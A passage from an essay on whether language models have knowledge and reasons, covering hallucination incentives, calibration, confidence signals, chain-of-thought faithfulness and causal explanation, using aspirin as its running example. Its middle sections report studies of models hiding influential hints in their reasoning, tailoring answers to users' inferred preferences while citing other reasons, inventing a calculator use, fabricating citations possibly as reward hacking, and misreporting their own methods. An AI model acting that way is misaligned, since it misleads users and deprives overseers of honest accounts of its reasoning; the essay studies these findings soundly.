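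The argument also implies that if 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training text, a network should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong after this first stage. The network may remember those facts perfectly well. They matter to the estimate because Alan Turing showed that the share of a sample that appears exactly once estimates the chance that the next item will be one the sample doesn't contain. If many facts appear only once, many others are likely never to appear, and the network can only guess them. Many texts state the capital of France or that aspirin lowers fever, so this argument gives no reason to expect errors about those facts.

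In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, the version published in Nature, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) assume that the training text is free of errors and that questions arrive in the same proportions as in that text. They also assume that each fact has one standard wording and is random, so it can't be inferred from other facts. The network must be calibrated, which excludes one that answers "I don't know" to everything. The exact bound subtracts a correction that shrinks as the training set grows. If 20% of facts are seen only once, the guaranteed error rate is at least roughly 18% with 100 million examples, less any miscalibration, but only about 8% with a million.

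In controlled simulations, Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, found that errors rose roughly in line with the share of facts that appeared only once in the training data, as predicted. They also reduced errors by deliberately miscalibrating a model. Giving extra weight to about 6% of the training examples halved the error rate in some cases.

Invented references fit the estimate less well. Authors and publishers mention most publications many times, so few should appear only once in the training data, yet models have often invented references. Kalai and colleagues suggest that networks store titles less reliably than a database would. Their theory allows for this second source of error, but the count of facts seen once doesn't predict it.

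### Grading that rewards guesses

Later training could teach a model to admit ignorance. Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests discourage this by giving one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". Under that rule, a guess with any chance of being right has a higher expected score than admitting ignorance. Of ten influential benchmarks they examined, only one gave any credit for expressing uncertainty, and it gave very little.

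Two OpenAI models performed very differently on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 factual questions. o4-mini got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong, while GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong and declined to answer the rest. o4-mini had the higher accuracy, but if each right answer added a point and each error subtracted one, it would score about −56 per hundred questions and GPT-5-mini about −5.

Their remedy is to penalise errors and state the penalty in the question. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, declining earns 0 and an error costs t/(1−t). A model with probability *p* of being right should expect to gain from answering only if

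$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t} > 0,$$

which simplifies to *p* > *t*. For a threshold of 75%, the penalty is 3 points. A model that is 80% sure can expect to gain 0.2 points by answering, and one that is 60% sure can expect to lose 0.6.

Kalai and colleagues tried this on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. All four declined to answer more often as the threshold rose, but with penalties of 3 and 9 points for a wrong answer, each would still have scored better by never answering.

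This shows that common grading rules favour guessing, but it is harder to establish that they cause models to guess. Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, compared open models before and after later training and found that the rate of fabricated citations rose from 4.8% to 56.7%. Asking for citations raised the rate sharply in the fully trained models but not, on the whole, in the versions that had only learned to predict text. This would be expected if training rewarded answers that look well sourced, but the models may just have been following the instruction to cite something. Naboulsi also predicted that the increase would be concentrated where the incentive to fabricate was strongest, and it wasn't. An experiment that varied the reward during training would be needed to settle the question.

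*Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) describes roughly this kind of experiment. Moderate rewards for saying "I don't know" significantly reduced wrong answers without severely harming performance, particularly in larger models. So incentives can change how often models guess, but this doesn't establish how much of their guessing is caused by existing benchmarks.

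### Could a model ever decline to guess?

In *Incentives or Ontology?*, Ackermann and Emanuilov (2025) reject the whole diagnosis. They argue that a transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, has to continue the text whether or not it has any basis for the continuation. In their view, its probabilities reflect patterns of words, so it has no uncertainty about the world to act on, and changing the rewards alters only its style. In their experiments, an external checker eliminated false answers by comparing each claim with a structured store of facts and forcing the model to abstain when the claim failed the check.

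Kalai and colleagues also think that learning to predict text produces errors, but the two sides disagree about whether a model can learn when to abstain. A transformer has to produce some text, but that text can be "I don't know". OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* also says that hallucinations aren't inevitable because models can abstain. The external checker is a good safeguard for claims its store covers, but it can't show that a network is unable to track its own errors.

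*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (Kumaran, Daw and colleagues, 2026) reports direct evidence that some models use their confidence to decide whether to answer. The researchers gave four models 1,000 multiple-choice questions and recorded the probability each model gave to its chosen answer. They then repeated the questions with an added option to abstain. The models were more likely to abstain on questions they had first answered with low confidence, and this effect was about ten times as large as those of the alternative explanations they tested.

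To test causation, they took 50 questions that Gemma 3 27B had answered correctly, 25 with confidence and 25 without, and subtracted its average activations on the second group from those on the first. Adding the resulting direction to the model's activations on new questions made the model abstain less often, and subtracting the direction made it abstain more often. This contradicts Ackermann and Emanuilov, and also the claim by Quattrociocchi and colleagues that models have no internal monitor of uncertainty. They left a fifth model, Llama 3.1 70B, out of the analysis, and it abstained only 4% of the time, so a model with such a signal won't necessarily make much use of it.

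Live Science's *Why OpenAI's solution to AI hallucinations would kill ChatGPT tomorrow* raises the more practical objection that users would probably leave a chatbot that said "I don't know" to even 30% of questions. That may be true, and it would explain why developers tolerate guessing, but it is an objection to selling such a model rather than to the analysis.

### Calibration before and after later training

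Networks trained only to predict text tend to be well calibrated, as expected from the mathematics of their training. Later training often makes their calibration worse. OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 gave an average gap between confidence and accuracy on a set of multiple-choice questions of 0.7 percentage points before later training and 7.4 points after it. Moon compared successive stages of four small open models and found that overconfidence on multiple-choice questions rose by an average of 9 points when developers trained the models on comparisons between better and worse answers.

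In a talk titled *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai's co-author Santosh Vempala argues that later training destroys calibration, but "destroys" may be too strong. Moon notes earlier work in which models trained on human feedback looked badly calibrated until researchers adjusted the temperature, a single number that makes all of a model's probabilities more or less extreme. Adjusting the temperature can't improve the ranking of answers from most to least likely to be right, so the models must have retained that information.

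Some loss of calibration is desirable. A network that hasn't learned a birthday can match its training text by spreading its guesses across the year. "I don't know" is a better answer, even though it no longer matches the text. An assistant that answers this way can still be well calibrated in the everyday sense if any confidence it states is accurate.

Perfect calibration isn't enough for knowledge, either. On the test where 80 of 100 drugs lower fever, a model that answers "yes" with 80% confidence every time is perfectly calibrated but doesn't distinguish the drugs that work from those that don't. Kalai and colleagues give a more extreme example, a model that is always wrong and always reports 0% confidence.

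A model may also have a useful sense of its accuracy without being able to follow an explicit rule about it. Moon told 12 versions of small open models to abstain when the probability that their answer was right fell below a stated threshold. At a threshold of 75%, adding an instruction to reply only with an answer or "I abstain" raised abstentions from 20% to 91%. But with that instruction, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% changed abstentions by less than one percentage point. The models barely responded to the threshold even when Moon told them the probability that their answer was right. The larger models that Kalai and colleagues tested did respond, so this failure may be limited to small models. Still, frequent abstention should not be taken as evidence that a model knows its limits.

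### Familiar names

Models also have a cruder signal for whether a name is familiar. In 2025 Anthropic researchers traced it in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Some of the network's internal features are active by default and push it towards saying that it can't answer. A familiar name, such as Michael Jordan, activates other features that suppress the default ones. When the researchers asked about an invented person, Michael Batkin, the model said it didn't know who he was. When they artificially activated the familiarity features, it said he was a chess player.

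The signal also fails without any interference. When asked for a paper by the computer scientist Andrej Karpathy, the model named a famous one he didn't write. It evidently recognised his name but didn't have the answer. Familiarity is good evidence that the training text discussed someone, but much weaker evidence that the network learned a particular fact about them. Questions about obscure uses of aspirin may therefore risk wrong answers, because the drug's name is so well known.

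Asking about invented names is a convenient way to test whether a model admits that it doesn't know. *Comparative assessment of large language models for microbial phenotype assignment* reports a test of 57 models on 200 species that don't exist, with a prompt that explicitly allowed "NA" as a reply. Error rates ranged from 0.5% for GPT-5-nano to 92% for a small Llama model. But a model that replied "NA" to everything would score perfectly, just as a model that always says yes does well when most of the correct answers are yes, so the test needs real species as well.

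### How accurate are current models?

The leading models answer far more factual questions correctly than they did a year ago. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* tests factual recall across fields including health, law and software. It reports three figures: the share of questions a model gets right, a net score that subtracts wrong answers from right ones, and a "hallucination rate", the share of wrong answers among all questions the model didn't get right.

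Claude Fable 5.2 leads with 79% right and a net score of 67, which implies that it gets about 12% wrong and declines or only partly answers about 9%. When it doesn't give the right answer, it gives a wrong one more than half the time. If each wrong answer lost 9 points, the penalty for a threshold of 90%, these answers would score worse than giving no answers, though the model might decline more often if the prompt stated the penalty.

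Two versions of Google's Gemini 4 have the lowest hallucination rate, at 4%. *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks* reports that the older Gemini 3 Pro Preview got 54% right and had a hallucination rate of 88%, which means that about 40% of all its answers were wrong. Artificial Analysis has since made the test harder by removing questions that had become too easy, so the improvement is probably larger than these figures show.

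A low hallucination rate can also be a sign of ignorance, because a model can achieve one by declining to answer nearly every question. The next-lowest rate, 8%, belongs to LFM3-1.7B, a very small model. On the previous version of the test, a model with about a billion parameters had the lowest rate, 1%. The ranking also depends on the measure. On that earlier version, GPT-6 Astra had the best net score, 44, although Claude Fable 5.1 got the most questions right.

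These tests measure what models can recall. A system that searches uses a different process, whose reliability depends on which pages it finds and how well it reads them. Naboulsi cites hallucination rates of 17% to 33% for commercial legal research tools that searched a database of cases before answering. Those figures date from 2025 and come from specialised products rather than today's leading assistants, but they show that access to the right documents doesn't guarantee a right answer.

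For the aspirin claim, an assistant's overall score matters less than its score on well-known medical facts. Errors on these should be rare, and current assistants very likely meet any reasonable standard of reliability there. The same assistants may fall short of that standard when asked about a drug that few people have written about.

### Is reliability enough?

BonJour's clairvoyant, Norman, has reliable beliefs about where the President is but no idea why he has them. In Keith Lehrer's similar case, from 1990, a surgeon implants a device in Mr Truetemp's head without telling him. The device measures the temperature and makes him believe the result. Truetemp thinks that it is 104 degrees. He is right, as he always is about temperatures, but he has never checked and doesn't know why the thought occurred to him. Lehrer concluded that Truetemp has accurate information but not knowledge.

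Reliabilists can reply that Truetemp ignores a good reason to doubt his thought, since people know that precise temperatures don't normally pop into their heads. The case would then show that a reliable belief isn't knowledge if the believer's other evidence undermines it, rather than that knowledge requires supporting reasons. The intuition that Truetemp lacks knowledge is also less stable than philosophers once assumed. Stacey Swain and colleagues reported in 2008 that people were more willing to say Truetemp knows the temperature if they had just read about someone who was clearly guessing.

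Like Norman and Truetemp, a language model may have no access to what makes its answers accurate. But Truetemp's device gives him no sense of when to trust it, whereas the models that Kumaran and colleagues studied have an internal signal that rises and falls with their accuracy, and they decline to answer when it is low. If Truetemp felt unsure whenever the device was likely to be wrong, and then kept quiet, he would seem much closer to knowing the temperature. He would also have an excellent reason to believe his next thought about the temperature if he had checked a thousand earlier ones against a thermometer and found them accurate. Similarly, a model whose developer gave it its own good test results would have a reason to trust its answers about common drugs, though that reason would not concern aspirin's effect on the body.

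Internalists will say that this is the wrong kind of reason, or at least not enough. In *The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models*, Hila (2024) accepts that models reliably pass on information but holds that knowledge requires reflective justification, which means understanding the basis for a claim. In his view, the people who ran the trials had that justification, and the model passes on their results without acquiring it. Hila allows people who can't assess the evidence themselves to check the reliability of a source instead, but many people who take aspirin have neither assessed the evidence nor checked a source. If they know that aspirin lowers fever, a reliable model's lack of reflection can't by itself show that the model doesn't know it.

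## Testing whether a model has reasons and acts on them

An internalist would say that a model's belief that aspirin lowers fever is justified only if the model has reasons for it and holds it because of them, however well the model scores on tests. Published trials provide good reasons, but a particular model may be unable to state any of them. Or it may state them fluently when asked, even though they had nothing to do with its answer. The pharmacist who has read the trials but believes the claim because of her horoscope is in the same position.

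Reasons are useful even if reliability is enough for knowledge. A score of 98% on common drugs applies equally to all of them and gives a user no evidence to examine about any particular one. A user who hears that aspirin worked within half an hour in a trial of 392 feverish adults can look up the trial, criticise its design, and give up the belief if the researchers retract the study. The reason also shows the limits of the belief, because the trial tested a single dose in adults with respiratory infections and so doesn't support giving aspirin to a child or taking it all week.

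### When a belief rests on a reason

In philosophy, the *basing relation* is the link between a belief and the reason for which someone holds it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Basing Relation*, most analyses require the reason to cause the belief in the right way. In Alvin Plantinga's example, a man sees Sylvia, gets flustered and spills hot tea on his leg. His belief that he sees Sylvia helps to cause his belief that his leg hurts, but it isn't his reason for believing that his leg hurts.

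On a rival, dispositional account mentioned in *Epistemic basing relation* (Bondy, 2017), a belief rests on a reason if the believer would tend to revise or drop the belief on losing the reason. Another account is based on what believers would say in defence of their beliefs. Language models would easily meet that standard, because they can nearly always produce a defence.

In 1971, Keith Lehrer described a superstitious lawyer who believes his client is innocent of a murder because of a card reading. The lawyer then finds a complicated argument that shows the client's innocence, and he sees that it does. But the crime is so horrible that the argument would never have convinced him without the cards. Lehrer thought the argument could still give the lawyer knowledge. Goldman disagreed, because the lawyer's belief depends only on the cards. More recently, Silva's *Does Doxastic Justification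 Have a Basing Requirement?* challenged the demand that a justified belief rest on good reasons. If Lehrer or Silva is right, a model that can give a sound argument for its answer may be justified whatever produced the answer.

Most epistemologists keep the requirement, and Kevin McCain's version of it suggests a test. He holds, roughly, that one thing causes another if changing the first would change the second in a regular way. Testers can remove or alter one of a model's reasons and see whether its answer changes.

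### Reasoning text

The most obvious place to look for a model's reasons is its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering. A chain of thought is faithful to the extent that the reasons in it are the ones that produced the answer.

In the standard test, researchers ask a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint that points to one of the options. If the model switches to that option, they conclude that the hint influenced it and check whether the reasoning acknowledges the hint. The faithfulness rate is

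$$\frac{\text{influenced answers whose reasoning acknowledges the hint}}{\text{all influenced answers}}.$$

In 2025 Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic ran this test with six types of hint. Young (2026) reports in *Lie to Me* that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints that had influenced it only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. Unfaithful reasoning tended to be longer than faithful reasoning. A model trained by reinforcement learning to exploit hints for reward mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

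Young repeated the test on 12 open-weight reasoning models with 498 questions. The hints always pointed to a wrong answer, and they changed the models' answers in 10,276 cases. Faithfulness ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale and had almost no relation to the models' size. It varied a good deal with the content of the hint:

| What the hint told the model | Reasoning acknowledged it |
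|---|---|
| It had chosen this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 53.9% |
| The question's metadata gives this answer as the key | 69.9% |
| The automated grader expects this answer | 77.7% |
| Someone got this answer by unauthorised access to the key | 79.4% |

DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in Young's test, almost twice its earlier rate. Young's hints were more explicit, the judge applied a broader definition of acknowledgement, and the model may have changed. The choice of judge also affects the score. Overall faithfulness was 69.7% when Claude Sonnet 4 was the judge and 82.6% when the judge was a combination of keyword matching and three other models. For Qwen3.5-27B, the two methods gave 68.3% and 98.9%. So no single percentage describes how faithful a model is, but every version of the test found some answers with influences the model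 did not disclose.

Users who read only the final answer learn even less. By a rough keyword count, the hint appeared in about 87.5% of the models' reasoning texts but only 28.6% of their answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, it appeared in 93% of its reasoning texts and none of its answers. Young interprets this gap as suppression, though a short answer leaves out most of the reasoning anyway.

Newer and larger models have the same problem. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (Gema, Rajani and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 open-weight models with up to 1.6 trillion parameters. The models were given evidence of a user's preferences, such as political views or a sceptical attitude to experts, and the study checked whether their reasoning recorded a decision to tailor the answer. Every model recorded this decision less often when the evidence came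 from a tool than when identical text came in the user's message, with a difference of between 8 percentage points (GLM 5.2) and 77 (OLMo 3.1-32B). The models also recorded it less often when they had to infer the preference from raw emails or notes. Telling them that someone would monitor their reasoning did not reliably make them record it more often. An assistant with access to a user's email could therefore play down aspirin because the user distrusts drugs, but give purely medical reasons.

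A model's explanation can be faithful without justifying its answer. For example, it might accurately report that the model chose an answer because it chose the same one last week, but that is a bad reason for choosing it.

### Does the answer need the reasoning?

A model might disclose every influence and still write reasoning that makes no difference to its answer. To test this, researchers cut the reasoning short or insert a mistake, then let the model continue. For example, a model might write that fever fell in the trials and then recommend aspirin. A tester can change the reasoning to "fever did not fall". If the model still recommends aspirin without comment, it evidently wasn't relying on that sentence. If it corrects the mistake, the result is harder to interpret, because the model must have got the correct information from somewhere else.

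*From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) uses inserted errors of this kind and finds that the role of the reasoning depends on how difficult the task is. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) describes earlier findings that fit this. Reasoning tends to be faithful when a model needs it to get the answer, but it can also be "performative", continuing long after the model has settled on its answer. *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (2026) cites an experiment in which probes applied before the model had written any reasoning predicted whether it would use a hint. Their predictions were as accurate as those of another model that read the whole text.

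The aspirin claim is a poor test of whether a model's written reasoning affects its answer, because the question is so easy. A current model can answer it without writing anything first, so any reasoning it does write probably has little effect. Written reasoning is more likely to affect the answer in a complicated case, with several drugs and a patient's history to consider.

### How a model added 36 and 59

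Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues took a more direct approach in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), tracing the computation inside Claude 3.5 Haiku. They built a more interpretable replacement for parts of the model, used it to work out which internal features affected which others, and checked the result by suppressing or swapping features in the original model.

The model computed 36 + 59 by two routes at once. One produced a rough estimate of the sum, near 92. The other used only the last digits, 6 and 9, to get an answer ending in 5. Together these gave 95. When asked how it had got the answer, the model described the schoolbook method of adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1 and adding the tens.

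Other models also add in unfamiliar ways. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* describes three mid-sized models that represent numbers as points on a helix and add by manipulating the helix. Goodfire, an interpretability company, found an addition module that solves several smaller sums in parallel. For 6 + 8, it works out the remainders that the answer leaves when divided by 2, 5 and 10 (0, 4 and 4).

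Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) suggests that the explanation was wrong because the model learned to explain arithmetic from explanations that people had written, but had to learn mental arithmetic without any such guide.

The example shows that a model can have a reason without acting on it. The schoolbook method is an excellent reason to believe that the answer is 95, and the model could state it, but it reached its answer another way. The model resembles Lehrer's lawyer, except that it relied on a method that works rather than on cards. A reliabilist can accept that the model knew the answer. An internalist who requires basing should say that it lacked this justification, though it could acquire it by writing the sum out and using what it had written.

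Lindsey and colleagues also found reasoning that did reflect the model's computation. When the model had to find the square root of 0.64, it computed the square root of 64 as a step. When it had to find the cosine of 23,423, it claimed to have used a calculator, which it didn't have, and the researchers could find no sign of a calculation. In a third case, the model had to multiply the same cosine by 5, and a user suggested that the final answer was 4. The model worked backwards from 4 and reported a cosine of 0.8. When the researchers changed the suggested answer, the reasoning changed to match it, but the same change made no difference to the square root.

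In a medical example, the researchers described a pregnant woman with high blood pressure and abdominal pain and asked the model what other symptom to check for. It suggested visual disturbances. Internally, it had represented preeclampsia, a dangerous condition of pregnancy that the researchers had not mentioned. When they suppressed that representation, the model instead suggested loss of appetite, a symptom of the gallbladder problems it had also represented. The preeclampsia diagnosis had therefore helped produce the original answer.

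These examples are selected successes. The method gave satisfying results for about a quarter of the prompts the researchers tried, and even then it captured only a fraction of the model's computation. It can show that some answers rest on good reasons and others don't, but not how common each kind is.

### Explanations of ordinary behaviour

Tests that use planted hints or selected sums may be unrepresentative. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) found unfaithful reasoning on standard questions without planted hints. Reasoning models did better than others but were not entirely faithful.

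*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong et al., 2026) judges explanations by whether they predict what a model will do when someone edits its prompt. For example, in 26 of 30 attempts, Gemma 3 27B wrongly claimed that a function would return numbers from 2 to 9, when the true range was 2 to 11. The function's inputs were named "max" and "min". When the researchers renamed them "a" and "b", the error occurred only once in 30 attempts, which shows that the misleading names had caused most of the errors.

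They then gave another model three tools for reading a network's activations and asked it to predict the effects of such edits. None of the tools improved its predictions. The tools usually revealed both the feature of the prompt and the behaviour, but almost never showed that the feature caused the behaviour. So finding "clinical trial" among a model's active concepts while it answers a question about aspirin would be weak evidence that a trial is the model's reason for its answer.

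### Cited sources

A citation can justify an answer only if the source exists, the source supports the claim, and the answer depends on the source. Existence is the easiest of these to check, yet models have often cited sources that don't exist. A real source that doesn't support the claim is more misleading than an invented one, because a reader who finds that the paper is real may stop checking. For example, a trial of aspirin for preventing heart attacks is a real trial of the right drug, but it doesn't support a claim that aspirin reduces fever.

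A model can also give a correct citation without having learned anything from the cited paper. Lindsey and colleagues studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku completed a reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The model correctly gave the year as 1995, partly by addition, using the same feature for "ends in 6 plus ends in 9" that it had used for 36 + 59. The volume number ends in 6, and the year before the journal's first volume, 1959, ends in 9. When the researchers replaced this feature with one for "ends in 9 plus ends in 9", the predicted year changed to 1998. A person who gave the right year would normally have read the reference somewhere, but the model calculated at least part of it.

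Even a model given a source may not base its answer on it. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) describes models that were told to follow a source but sometimes overrode it. With opposing sources, Claude Sonnet argued in 65.1% of its reasoning texts that the source was misinformation before giving an answer that departed from it. GPT-4o more often departed from the source without mentioning it. DeepSeek-V3 followed the source in 81.3% of cases.

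Rejecting a bad source is sensible, and a doctor should reject a leaflet that claims aspirin raises fever. But if a model rejects the leaflet and still presents its answer as a summary of it, the reader can't see what the answer is based on. If the model states its objection in the answer, and not only in its reasoning, the reader can at least assess the objection.

### Tracing an answer to training data

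An assistant without a search tool got its belief about aspirin from its training text, so perhaps its justification lies there. Searching that text for passages that state the claim is fairly simple if the developer has published it. But a passage can match an answer word for word without having affected it. The real test compares the model with one trained without a set of documents *D*:

$$I(D) = \log p_\theta(a \mid q) - \log p_{\theta \setminus D}(a \mid q),$$

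where *a* is the answer to question *q*, θ is the original weights and θ∖*D* is the weights after training without *D*. A large positive value means that the documents made the answer more likely. Training a large model again for every set of documents would be far too expensive, so in practice researchers have to estimate the difference.

This test has a particular problem with well-known facts. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes a table with four legs at the corners and a fifth in the middle, where either the four or the fifth alone would hold it up. Thousands of documents support the claim about aspirin in a similar way. Suppose the probability of "yes" is 0.99 with the whole corpus and still 0.99 after removing any single document, such as a trial report (the figures are invented). Each document's influence is then zero. Removing all the supporting documents together would have a large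 effect, but they would include trial reports, leaflets and advertisements, and we couldn't tell from the total effect which of them mattered.

A document can also cause a belief without being the believer's reason for it. *Epistemic Reasons II* gives the example of Jessie, whose brain lesion causes groundless beliefs. The lesion explains why she has the beliefs, but she has no reasons of her own for them. Unlike a lesion, a trial report contains evidence for the belief it causes. But the training loss treats true and false sentences alike, so the network may have learned the claim because it was common, regardless of the evidence. One could test this by training models on equal numbers of documents with good and bad evidence about invented drugs, to see whether the quality of the evidence makes any difference. The falsehoods that Slocum and colleagues implanted suggest that repetition has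 a large effect.

People also forget their sources, as the grandfather forgot where he learned about aspirin. If his belief needs a present reason, he could say that he feels sure and knows that such feelings have usually been right. A model with an accurate internal signal of confidence might have a similar reason, but its training documents are as unavailable to it as the forgotten source is to him.

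### People also misreport their reasons

*Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes a study in which 52 shoppers examined four pairs of stockings and chose the best. The pairs were identical, but shoppers preferred the one on the far right to the one on the far left by almost four to one. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and virtually everyone denied its influence when asked about it directly.

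Nisbett and Wilson argued that people answer such questions by judging what would plausibly have caused their choice, not by observing their own thinking. In several experiments, people who only read a description of the situation predicted much the same reasons that participants gave. Claude's account of how it added the numbers fits this pattern well, since anyone would guess that it had carried the 1. Nisbett and Wilson acknowledged that some people may have denied the influence of position to avoid looking silly, and that their studies didn't show that people can *never* report such influences accurately.

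Later evidence suggests that people have more insight into how they choose. *Parental rights or parental wrongs* reports that the weights people say they give to each factor usually correlate at 0.40 to 0.70 with the weights their choices reveal. In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, the average correlations were 0.57 to 0.86, and a third to a half of participants correctly described their whole method of choosing, two to three times as many as chance would predict.

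The closest figure for models is the 61% match Freedman and Toni found between stated and inferred priorities, but it isn't directly comparable because it covers only the top attribute. Letting the models reason first improved the match for three of the four model families but worsened it for the fourth, Ministral.

A model's mistaken account of how it came to believe something can't by itself show that it lacks knowledge, because people who know things make the same mistake. A nurse may know that aspirin lowers fever but be wrong about how she came to believe it. This doesn't make the model's account trustworthy, however. The shoppers who misreported their reasons also showed poor judgement, since they thought one pair was better when all four were the same. An internalist can say that their belief was unjustified for the same reason that a model's would be.

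### Training models to justify themselves

Sathish (2026), in *Pramana*, trained models to follow a method from Navya-Nyaya, a school of Indian logic that requires people to identify the source of a claim before arguing from it. The recognised sources are perception, inference, comparison and testimony. The model has to write six stages:

1. classify the doubt that needs resolving,
2. identify the sources of evidence,
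3. set out an argument in five parts, including a general rule and a concrete example,
4. test the conclusion by considering the alternative,
5. check for fallacies, and
6. state whether the result is knowledge or still a hypothesis.

The larger of the two models, with 8 billion parameters, was trained on 55 logic problems. It then got all 10 of its test problems right but followed the required format in only 4. Ten problems is a very small sample, and a model with a true success rate of 75% would get all ten right about one time in eighteen. The other six correct answers didn't fully follow the format, so the format wasn't necessary for them. Logic puzzles supply the relevant facts, so these results don't show whether the model would name a real source for a medical claim, or use that source.

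Training a model to write justifications may only make it better at writing them. Karvonen and colleagues instead trained models to predict whether a particular edit to the prompt would change their own behaviour. These predictions are easier to verify, and the models were trained on the measured results. They improved on new examples, including prompts from a different source and planted hints they hadn't trained on. Training them to write open-ended explanations gave mixed results. Predicting its own behaviour would help a model identify which of its stated reasons affect that behaviour, though a model can predict what it will do without having good reasons for it.

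For some problems, developers can design a system so that its answer depends on the reasons it gives. A model can translate a question into a program, which ordinary software then runs to produce the answer. Machine-checked proofs offer similar assurance in mathematics. No program can derive aspirin's effect on fever this way, so a medical answer needs a source that someone can inspect.

### Two answers about aspirin

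Suppose two assistants are asked whether aspirin lowers fever. The first finds the report of the trial of 392 adults and writes that a single dose lowered fever more than a placebo did, starting after half an hour, and that the finding applies to adults. The second writes that "numerous clinical studies, including a landmark trial in a leading journal," have confirmed the effect. Both are right about aspirin, but the second names no trial, so nobody can check its evidence, and the same sentence could be written about almost any drug.

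The first answer passes the checks for existence and support. To test whether it depends on the report, a tester can change the time aspirin takes to work to two hours in the copy that the search tool returns. If the assistant still writes "half an hour", it got that detail from somewhere else. The tester can also change the trial's result to no effect. The assistant should probably still say that aspirin lowers fever, because one trial shouldn't outweigh all the other evidence, but it should stop citing this trial in support. If it keeps the citation, it isn't basing the citation on what the trial found. Another version of the test replaces aspirin with an invented drug, so that the assistant has only the report to go on and its answer should match whatever the report found.

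If the assistant passes, an internalist has good grounds to say that it has a reason for its answer and is using it, at least while the report is part of the conversation. In a new conversation without the search tool, the same assistant will still say that aspirin lowers fever, but it will be more like the grandfather, who can't say where he learned it.

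## What causal explanation adds, and whether models have it

An assistant that relies on the trial of 392 adults has a good reason to say that aspirin lowers fever, but the trial doesn't explain why the drug works. In Plato's dialogue *Meno*, from the fourth century BC, Socrates treats this kind of explanation as the difference between true opinion and knowledge. He points out that a man with a correct opinion about the road to the city of Larissa will guide travellers there as well as a man who knows the way. Meno asks why anyone should then prefer knowledge. Socrates compares true opinions to the statues of Daedalus, which in legend were so lifelike that they ran off unless their owners tied them down. He says that people likewise lose their true opinions unless they reason out the cause.

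Philosophers often read this passage as an early version of the justified true belief analysis. But a good reason for believing something may not explain why it is true. Aristotle drew this distinction in his *Posterior Analytics*, using the example of planets, which don't twinkle as stars do. Someone who has noticed that nearby lights don't twinkle can infer that the planets are near. This gives knowledge *that* the planets are near, but they aren't near because they don't twinkle. Arguing from their nearness to their lack of twinkling gives knowledge of *why* they don't twinkle. Both arguments use the same two facts, so a system that had learned only that these facts go together couldn't tell which one explains the other.

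### What the mechanism of aspirin adds

Aspirin lowers fever by interrupting a chain of causes:

1. Immune cells that detect an infection release signalling proteins, such as interleukin-6.
2. In response, cells in the walls of the brain's blood vessels make more cyclooxygenase.
3. Cyclooxygenase begins the conversion of arachidonic acid, a fatty acid from cell membranes, into prostaglandin E2.
4. Prostaglandin E2 acts on neurons in the preoptic area, which in effect turn up the body's thermostat.
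5. Aspirin attaches a small chemical group to cyclooxygenase. This keeps arachidonic acid from reaching the part of the enzyme where the reaction happens, so the body makes less prostaglandin E2 and the temperature falls.

Someone who knows only that aspirin lowers fever can take it when feverish. Someone who knows the mechanism can also answer questions that the bare fact leaves open:

- Other drugs that block cyclooxygenase should lower fever too, and ibuprofen does.
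- Aspirin should be useless against heatstroke, because the thermostat is then at its normal setting and the body simply can't lose heat fast enough.
- If an experimenter injected prostaglandin E2 directly into an animal's brain, aspirin shouldn't prevent the resulting fever, because the injection bypasses the enzyme. Experiments in the 1970s bore this out.
- Cyclooxygenase also makes substances that protect the stomach lining and help blood to clot, so aspirin should irritate the stomach and thin the blood.

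Knowing how aspirin lowers fever isn't enough to predict all its effects. An overdose can *raise* body temperature by interfering with how cells use energy. A plausible mechanism can also mislead doctors badly. In the 1980s they gave heart attack survivors drugs that suppress irregular heartbeats, reasoning that irregular beats cause sudden death. A large trial then found that patients taking either of two of these drugs died more often than those taking a placebo. So a trial is better evidence that aspirin lowers fever than a mechanism is. Knowing the mechanism mainly helps us extend that fact to other drugs, other patients and situations that no trial has covered.

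### Seeing, doing and imagining

The computer scientist Judea Pearl sorts questions about causes into three levels. *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2021) matches them to seeing, doing and imagining, and illustrates two of them with aspirin and a headache.

| Level | Expression | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Association | $P(y \mid x)$ | What does a symptom tell us about the disease? |
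| Intervention | $P(y \mid do(x))$ | If I take aspirin, will it cure my headache? |
| Counterfactual | $P(y_x \mid x', y')$ | Was it the aspirin that stopped my headache? |

The *do* in the middle row means that we set a variable to a value instead of observing that it has that value. The counterfactual expression is the probability that *y* would have happened under *x*, given that *x′* and *y′* in fact happened.

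All three kinds of question have definite answers once we have a structural causal model, which gives each variable $V_i$ a rule

$$v_i = f_i(pa_i, u_i),$$

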